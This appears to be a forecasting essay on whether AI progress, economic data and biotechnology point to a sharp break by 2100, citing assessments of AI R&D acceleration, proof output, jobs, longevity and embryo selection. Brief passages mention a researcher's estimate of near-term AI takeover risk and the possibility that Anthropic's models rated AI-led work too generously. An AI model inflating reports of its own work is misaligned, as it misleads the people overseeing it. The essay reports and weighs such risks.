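The same experts are not necessarily underestimating economic growth, because a proof is about the easiest product for AI to deliver. A computer can check it within a day, and using it requires no permit or factory. A proof also adds almost nothing to output, and knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true has not made the economy of December 2026 measurably larger.

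Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because he expects fast progress in the laboratory and slow adoption outside it. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thinks his forecast was lower because he gave more weight to regulation, manufacturing and the time needed to open one city after another. But he was twice as confident as the median expert that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030.

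The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also base their growth forecasts little on how capable they expect AI to be. Even if the recent surprises persuaded them that the rapid scenario was certain, their forecast for 2030 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%. That forecast would be badly wrong only if the 3.3% were, and a mathematical proof provides little evidence about that.

The surprises are still weak evidence against the economists' growth forecasts. An economist who thought AI lacked the creativity for deep mathematics may have imagined a less capable AI when asked about the rapid scenario, and so underestimated growth. The delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it is also shortest in AI research, where developers can use a better model almost immediately to help build its successor. If growth explodes, it will probably start there, and forecasters who misjudge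 AI's abilities would misjudge the economy too.

Forecasts of how widely people use AI could in principle settle more of this, but even the current level of use is uncertain. LEAP's survey gave experts an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of American working hours in late 2024, and they predicted 18% for 2030. Murphy and colleagues note that the researchers who made the 2024 estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. At the midpoint, use was already twice what the experts had been told, and their forecast implies growth of a little over fourfold instead of ninefold. At the bottom of the range, the original figure was slightly too high.

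## What AI's measured progress and economic effects show

The number of working hours that involve AI is a late indicator of explosive growth. If such growth is coming, the first signs should appear inside AI companies. In autumn 2026, figures came out from inside three of the largest. Those from Anthropic and OpenAI show a sharp acceleration, while Google DeepMind reported none. Growth in the wider economy has hardly changed.

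### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at an AI company so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models, at least on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

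METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

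METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If that guess is right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

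The acceleration is less clear in the models that the public can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and no other change of pace. An acceleration can also come from a new method rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, although one of its four measures showed no speed-up. The gain from a new method may fade once developers have exploited it.

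Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice as much research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software requires both researchers and computers to run their experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of researchers' labour, so their labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

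That matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers must be about 6 times as productive if the exponent on labour is 0.5 (equal weight), less than 4 times if it is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3.

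### A faster pace or a runaway one

If AI progress doubled in speed and then held steady, the AI otherwise expected in 2036 would arrive in 2031. That would matter a great deal, but it would not be an explosion. If the speed doubled every year, the next three years would bring 14 years of progress at the old rate (2 + 4 + 8). METR's comparison of two periods is consistent with both cases, because progress would be faster in the second period either way.

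Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, since better models should help researchers more, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the assessment. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months.

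But METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. People are still indispensable to Anthropic's research, so by that test it remains on the moderate side. The tasks that AI can't do may also come to limit the pace of research.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that share kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 50% in early 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and that the work will be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

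Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and they may rate AI work too generously. AI's share of research is also a poor measure of how fast research is progressing. AI probably took over the easiest projects first, and its share could rise from 1% to 26% without anyone discovering more. Still, the increase is remarkable for six months, and it would be hard to explain if AI were only completing lines of code.

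Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models of July 2026 may already have passed an earlier warning level, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

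### How well OpenAI's models predict text

OpenAI measures progress at an earlier stage. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from the first stage, so companies should track how well their models predict. He published OpenAI's internal record even though it shows competitors where the company stands.

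The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have an L of zero. To make the scores easier to read, we can use e^(−L), which is a kind of average of the probabilities. The scores below are OpenAI's, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

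| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss scores of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's next level would take roughly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

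Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory against the view that pre-training had plateaued. They are good evidence on that point, but the ratio of seven is less reliable because it depends on a very slow starting period. The first line falls by only about 0.09 in four years, hardly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So OpenAI's models improved little on this measure for some years after GPT-4, and part of the recent speed may be catching up.

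Loss also can't keep falling at a steady rate. At 0.156 a year, a model starting from 0.76 would reach zero in about five years, but even an ideal model would score above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. The score covers only OpenAI's own code and excludes whatever a model gains by reasoning before it answers. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that loss is the right measure for regulating the pace of AI, but thought it better than computing power alone, since much of the recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

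OpenAI's record does not show why the loss fell faster. Pachocki writes that a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI produced those advances, it would be improving the stage of training that Pachocki considers the source of its intelligence.

### The wave of proofs

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often research papers mention them, then checked which had fallen. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis was one of many.

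The ranking addresses the concern that AI solves only problems nobody cares about. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results on these problems therefore didn't come from searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open math problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total would have been $400,000 to $4 million. The upper figure works out to about $11,000 per published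 result, less than two months' salary for a mathematician at many universities.

Vinge's definition requires minds that surpass people in every intellectual respect, and this is a large step in one of them. It has had almost no economic effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to follow once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well. The bottleneck is human attention, since a few thousand specialists can't read proofs as fast as machines write them.

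### Where progress is slower

Google DeepMind used AI just as heavily, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Although AI wrote most of the company's production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

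In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because ideas get harder to find, and AI could add a great deal of research effort while only keeping progress at its usual pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant newer models than the October index covered. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index, though outsiders can't inspect the index either.

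AI is also much worse at choosing research than at carrying it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, luck moves a score by about five points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November on newer models that were solving famous problems, and found no improvement. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

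The likely reason is how developers train models. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day and reward whatever works. Nobody can check so quickly whether a research proposal was worth funding, and experts often disagree. If AI improves slowly at this kind of judgement, people will continue to direct research even when AI does most of the work, and their judgement will limit the pace of research. Laboratories might also manage without good judgement by having AI try a hundred ideas and keep the ones that work. This is practical when each trial is cheap, but the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat that often.

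### What has reached the economy

Growth statistics show no sign of a break from past trends. American output has grown by about 2.4% a year recently, close to its usual pace. Growth would look normal even if AI were very useful to the people who use it. If AI assisted with 4% of working hours, the midpoint of the revised estimate for late 2024, and saved a quarter of the time in those hours, output per hour would rise by about 1% in total. Spread over two years, that is half a percentage point a year, which a mild recession or a strong year for investment could easily hide.

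Building data centres also adds to output, whether or not anyone uses them productively. A rise in growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth can speed up even if each company's growth rate stays the same, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one company with $10 billion in revenue triples it every year and another with $1 billion multiplies it by ten, their combined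 revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

Revenue can't grow fivefold a year for long in an ordinary economy. At that rate, revenue of $100 billion would exceed today's world output, roughly $120 trillion, in under five years. So by the early 2030s, either this growth will have slowed greatly or the economy will no longer be ordinary.

The labour market has changed more visibly. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off, so the loss falls on people looking for a first job or a new one.

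The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the timing is a reason for caution. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than six months old and few companies had reorganised any work around it. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may explain more of the gap in 2026 than it did in 2023. Even if AI explained the whole gap, 1.5 million jobs are about 1% of American employment. Farming's share of the workforce fell by about one percentage point every two years between 1900 and 1945.

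Call centres should show the effect of AI early, because the work consists of talking and typing. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs's *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry grew by about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its association's count, reported in The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

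A 5.3% fall in under three years is about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have replaced humans in 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year since 1950, so even in an occupation that looks ideal for AI, change has been close to the historical pace. The comparison is loose, because a company can automate many calls and keep its staff if customers start calling more, but it still counts against the idea that jobs disappear as soon as AI can do them.

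### Forty years from the power station to the factory

There was a similar delay when American factories electrified, a case that Paul David compared with computers. Around 1900, almost two decades after Edison opened his power station in 1882, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

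A factory in 1880 ran on one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts connected every machine to the shaft. Owners put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine and stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

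The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a single storey, with machines in the order the work required, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this took new buildings, cheaper power and managers who knew how to organise the work. Most owners would not tear down a sound factory to make the change, so they often waited until the old one wore out.

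If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the opening of Edison's power station, a forty-year lag like electricity's would put AI's productivity surge in the early 2060s. Computers took 25 years, from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 to the start of the American productivity surge in 1996, and the same lag would put AI's surge around 2047. Two cases are too few to establish a trend toward shorter lags. AI does have an advantage that electricity lacked, because it runs on computers and networks that most offices already own.

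The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalized from this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people remained in control. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. Their position is close to the moderate scenario.

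After a year and a half of rapid progress, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their argument with a third author, Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with those who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI.

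Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

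The electrical precedent is imperfect because a dynamo could not redesign a factory. People spent much of the forty years working out better layouts, training engineers and making power cheaper. AI that can do research could do much of the equivalent work itself, including designing faster drug trials and robots for jobs that software alone can't do. It could also learn a company's existing procedures, as a new employee does, so the company would not need to reorganise before benefiting.

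How much this would help depends on what the delay consists of. Suppose a forty-year delay consists of 25 years of design and learning and 15 years of construction, replacement of old equipment and political argument. If AI made the design and learning ten times as fast, the delay would fall to 17.5 years. If design and learning took only 15 of the forty years, the same speedup would leave a delay of 26.5 years. In either case, the moderate scenario could still end before 2100, and the economy of the early 2030s would look fairly normal.

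The reply is strongest for AI research, where a laboratory can start using a new model the day it finishes training. It is weakest where other people can block or delay a change. Many places have been slow to allow driverless cars, which Kapoor and colleagues consider safer than human drivers, and it isn't clear that more intelligent cars would be allowed sooner. AI can persuade people and draft legislation, but voters may object more strongly as it takes over more of their work.

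### What to watch over the next few years

Several of these measurements could show well before 2050 which of the two futures the world is heading towards. The table combines thresholds from the sources with judgements about what would count as a clear signal.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Fits gradual change | Points towards a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of Anthropic's progress, relative to 2024–2025 | 1.9 times | Stays near 2 or falls back | Passes 3 by 2028 and keeps rising |
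| OpenAI's log-perplexity | below 0.8 | Levels off above 0.70 | Passes 0.68 in 2027 without slowing |
| Agreement with experts on research proposals (TASTE) | 60% at best | Stays well below 77% | Exceeds the human 77% |
| AI-written papers on open-ended questions | rejected | Experts keep rejecting them | Experts regularly accept them |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | 1.7% (1950–2023) | Stays below about 2% | Reaches 4% across the economy |
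| Growth of American output | about 2.4% | Stays below about 4% | Approaches 15% by 2030 |

The 4% for tasks is the rate in the computer industry, and at that rate growth eventually explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model. The 15% comes from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The surveyed economists expected far less even if AI progressed very rapidly, so 6% for several years would show that most of them had misjudged the economic effects.

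If a singularity were coming, research at AI companies should speed up first, then machines would take over tasks faster, and then economic output would grow faster. Low growth in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence against a singularity if measures of AI research were still rising. If those measures had stalled by 2028, and AI still couldn't choose good projects or run them alone, a singularity before 2040 would look much less likely.

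The case is harder if AI research becomes fully automatic by 2030 and growth stays at 3% for another ten years. The economy would then look as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the research that determines how capable AI becomes would no longer need people. Growth figures would not show this, so outsiders would depend on what the companies disclose. Pachocki wants developers to adopt prediction loss as a shared measure, but they would need to test on the same text, and OpenAI tests on its own private code, which no rival can use.

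## How much human bodies and minds might change

Even if machines never surpass people, the moderate scenario fails if people change enough. Bostrom's conditions for posthumanity, such as living for 500 years or having a mind far beyond that of the most capable person alive, show how large a clear break would be. Treatments for ageing, genetic selection and editing, brain implants, and computer copies of brains might eventually cause such a break, but they differ in how quickly they could affect a whole population. For example, people who are already adults can take a pill, while an edited embryo needs about twenty years to grow up.

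### Why long lives are hard to lengthen

Rich countries have few early deaths left to prevent. After about age 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If doctors halved that risk at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk of a 62-year-old today, and life expectancy would rise by only about eight years. To do much better, they would have to slow ageing itself, so that the risk took longer to double.

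In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, argued that average life expectancy was unlikely ever to pass 85. Optimists expected it to keep rising by three years a decade. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues tested both views against records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years, or about 2.2 years a decade, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, published by Olshansky's university, UIC. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

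Those figures follow whole populations in a given year, so a bad decade can distort them. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows people born in the same year, using six forecasting methods for 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average about 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and no birth year is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, because so few now die that there is little left to gain. Better medicine for the old can't undo that part, since it has already happened. The gains still slow if future death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

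The slowdown doesn't prove a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compares 450 regions of Western Europe. In the regions with the lowest life expectancy, men's life expectancy rose by 129 days a year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the top tenth of regions the fall was much smaller, from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. People that age are dying of things their neighbours in Switzerland or northern Italy avoid. If the top regions kept up their 2010s pace from 2019 to 2100, men there would gain about 17 years and women about 10, less than the 21 years that Americans gained between 1900 and 1950.

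All of this work extrapolates from the record of ordinary medicine. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, a reply to Olshansky on the life-extension advocacy site Fight Aging!, argues that past medicine treated the symptoms of ageing and that an industry aimed at its causes should do much better over several decades. This is a fair objection to any claim about 2100, and Olshansky partly agrees. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and hopes that research on ageing will break it. But the reply concedes that no such treatment is yet in wide use, so its forecast depends on therapies with no track record.

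### Forecasts of life expectancy

Experts on the LEAP panel expect AI to extend the human lifespan but not transform it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. By the rule that each halving of death rates adds eight years, a life expectancy of 95 would require death rates about a quarter of today's at every age. That would be a great achievement, and it would be well within the moderate scenario.

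Other forecasters give more weight to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that a modest success against ageing could lead to far larger ones. He was responding to the Harvard biologist David Sinclair, who at the time expected a gain of perhaps 30% at most.

In a 2022 tournament, Metaculus's professional forecasters expected life expectancy in the G7 countries to rise significantly by 2052, and they gave advanced countries a small chance of reaching longevity escape velocity. For 2122, several added at least ten years, and in some cases 25, to the United Nations projection for 2100. That projection is roughly 90 for these countries, which implies a life expectancy of about 100 to 115. Many also expected the human species to be very different by then, and most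 thought surprisingly long lives were more likely than surprisingly short ones.

Forecasts on the site's open questions were more optimistic. In December 2024 the median date on Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) was 2052, with a quarter of the probability before 2037 and a quarter after 2151. The median on Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019), which asks about an average of 100 years, was 2060. So the open crowd gave even odds by 2052 to an outcome the professionals had thought unlikely. Such a milestone is easier for one small country to reach than for the whole G7, but people who believe in life extension are also more likely to answer these questions. The professionals' view deserves more weight, though nobody has a track record on forecasts this far ahead.

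A country that reached escape velocity in 2052 with a life expectancy of 90, and then gained exactly one year every year, would have a life expectancy of 138 in 2100. That is far below Bostrom's threshold of 500, but it would be hard to say that people there aged as they do now. The moderate scenario would therefore fail well before life expectancy reached that threshold.

### Trials against ageing

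In 2026, an ambitious ageing trial began by treating one man's left eye with ER-100. The treatment uses a virus to carry three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. Embryos use these genes to keep cells unspecialised. In an old cell, a limited dose seems to restore youthful behaviour without erasing the cell's identity. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that the method regrew optic nerves in mice and restored some of their sight, but that researchers worry it could turn some cells cancerous. The company behind it, Life Biosciences, is treating glaucoma first and says it isn't attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet.

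The first phase of the trial will test only whether ER-100 is safe. It will give one injection to each of 12 patients and may last up to five years, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). It could run until 2031, and later phases, which test whether a treatment works, usually take several more years. An approved eye treatment in the late 2030s would be good progress, and a version for the whole body would need its own trials. Money is not the main obstacle, since Altos Labs, one company in the field, started with $3 billion.

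Researchers also need a quick way to tell whether a treatment slows ageing, because waiting for healthy people to die takes decades. They hope to use ageing clocks, computer models that estimate a person's biological age from, for example, proteins in the blood. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, September 2026) reports that six such clocks gave younger readings for people taking rentosertib, a drug for lung disease. But the drug may simply have made sick people healthier, since serious illness can change many of the proteins that the clocks measure. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) stresses how hard it is to separate slower ageing from successful treatment. A trial in healthy people would be more informative.

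### Choosing and editing embryos

Couples who use IVF can already pay companies to rank their embryos by genetic predictions of disease risk, height or intelligence. The method changes no genes. It picks the most promising of the combinations that the parents happened to produce, so the gain depends on how many embryos they have and how good the predictor is. For IQ, where the standard deviation is 15 points, the expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

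gain = e × 15 × √(R² / 2)

R² is the share of the differences between people's scores that the predictor explains. The 2 appears because the genetic variance among embryos from the same parents is only about half that among unrelated people. The factor e measures how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, and is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Share of differences explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
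|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 50% (about the most that genes could explain) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the predictors then available. In 2024 the company Heliospect told prospective clients to expect more than six points from choosing among ten embryos, which would require a predictor like the one in the second row. Such claims may be too high. Predictors partly pick up the effects of family background, which embryos of the same couple share, and they work less well for people without European ancestry. Most couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos. Nobody can check the results until the children are old enough to be tested.

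The technique affects a population very slowly. A child born in 2030 turns 20 in 2050, when almost every working adult will have been born before the technique could have made a difference. The next table assumes a six-point gain, one round of selection and generations of equal size.

| Year | Share of people aged 20–64 born since 2030 | Average gain if all parents select | Average gain if 10% do |
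|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2% | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 2060 | 24% | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| 2075 | 58% | 3.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 2100 | 100% | 6 points | 0.6 points |

Even 10% is optimistic for 2030, because only about 2.6% of American births in 2023 were from IVF. Small average gains have a larger effect at the extremes. If a tenth of people gained six points, the number with an IQ above 145 would rise by about a quarter, which might speed up research a little. But the most intelligent of eight billion people is probably more than six standard deviations above average, so Bostrom's threshold, two standard deviations higher still, would be some 125 points above today's mean. Selection once per generation can't come close to that by 2100.

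Two other methods could do more. One would be to turn skin cells into eggs and sperm, which would let laboratories breed several generations of embryos in a dish before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that ten generations might add up to 130 IQ points, though nobody knows whether genetic effects keep adding up so far outside the human range. Scientists have turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy mice. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells by a related method, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

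Editing embryos could also change many genes at once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Most countries that regulate the practice forbid it. Regulators have approved gene editing for sickle-cell disease, but that treatment changes a patient's blood cells, and their children don't inherit the edits. In *Nature* in 2025, the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues predicted that editing many variants in an embryo would become feasible within about three decades. Even if parents and governments accepted the technique at once, a child born from such an embryo in 2055 would be 45 in 2100.

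### Implants that read the brain

Brain implants skip the wait for a new generation, because surgeons can fit them in adults. Today's devices mostly read the brain. Electrodes in the area that controls movement record nerve cells firing while the patient tries to move or speak, and software learns which patterns go with which movements or sounds. A review of trials up to 2023 counted only 67 people with such implants, and Elon Musk's company Neuralink had added about 20 by early 2026. (Devices that stimulate nerves, such as cochlear implants for deaf people, are far more common.)

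Brain implants can help paralysed patients a great deal, but they do not yet match what healthy people do unaided. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempted speech into words with about 97% accuracy, at around 30 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

Brain implants may never improve healthy people's abilities much. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in 2024 that people type, speak and play games at only about 10 bits of information a second, apparently because the brain makes decisions that slowly. If they are right, a faster connection to a computer would be little use to someone with working hands. To help such a person, an implant would have to improve memory or reasoning inside the brain, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

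The history of cochlear implants suggests how long brain implants might take to come into wide use. American regulators approved a cochlear implant for adults in 1984, and surgeons had fitted about a million worldwide by 2022, or one for every 8,000 people. Laser eye surgery spread to tens of millions of mostly healthy people in less time, because it is quick and cheap and rarely does serious harm. A brain implant would need similar safety and an obvious benefit before most people wanted one. Neither looks likely by 2050, but there would be plenty of time for both by 2100.

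### Copying a brain

Brain emulation, or uploading, would change the human condition most. Researchers have made more progress in mapping the wiring of brains than in making computer models behave like the originals. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and a consortium published that of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000, in 2024. The number of neurons in the largest complete map therefore doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 620,000 times as many as the fly, so at that pace a complete human map would come around 2107. This trend rests on only two points, and automated microscopes could easily beat it. But a 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is over a million times larger.

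Simulation is further behind. In 2024, researchers used a model of the whole fly brain to correctly predict many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, but the model applied the same simple rule to every neuron and couldn't learn. The worm is a worse sign for emulation, because forty years after it was first mapped, no simulation reproduces all its behaviour. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how brain chemicals alter it, and a person's memories probably depend on both.

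Some of the professionals at Metaculus nevertheless imagined a 2122 in which most people are uploads. Uploads, even exact copies of a person's mind, wouldn't have counted as human under the tournament's rules, which defined humans as beings similar enough to people of 2022 to have children with them, using medical help that existed in 1900. A genius born from a selected embryo would meet that definition.

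### A century of biology in ten years

Slow generational turnover, long safety trials and cautious regulators all make the moderate scenario more likely through 2050. They have much less effect by 2100, because seventy-four years is long enough for several rounds of trials, for one country to permit what others forbid, and for a generation born after the change to fill the workforce.

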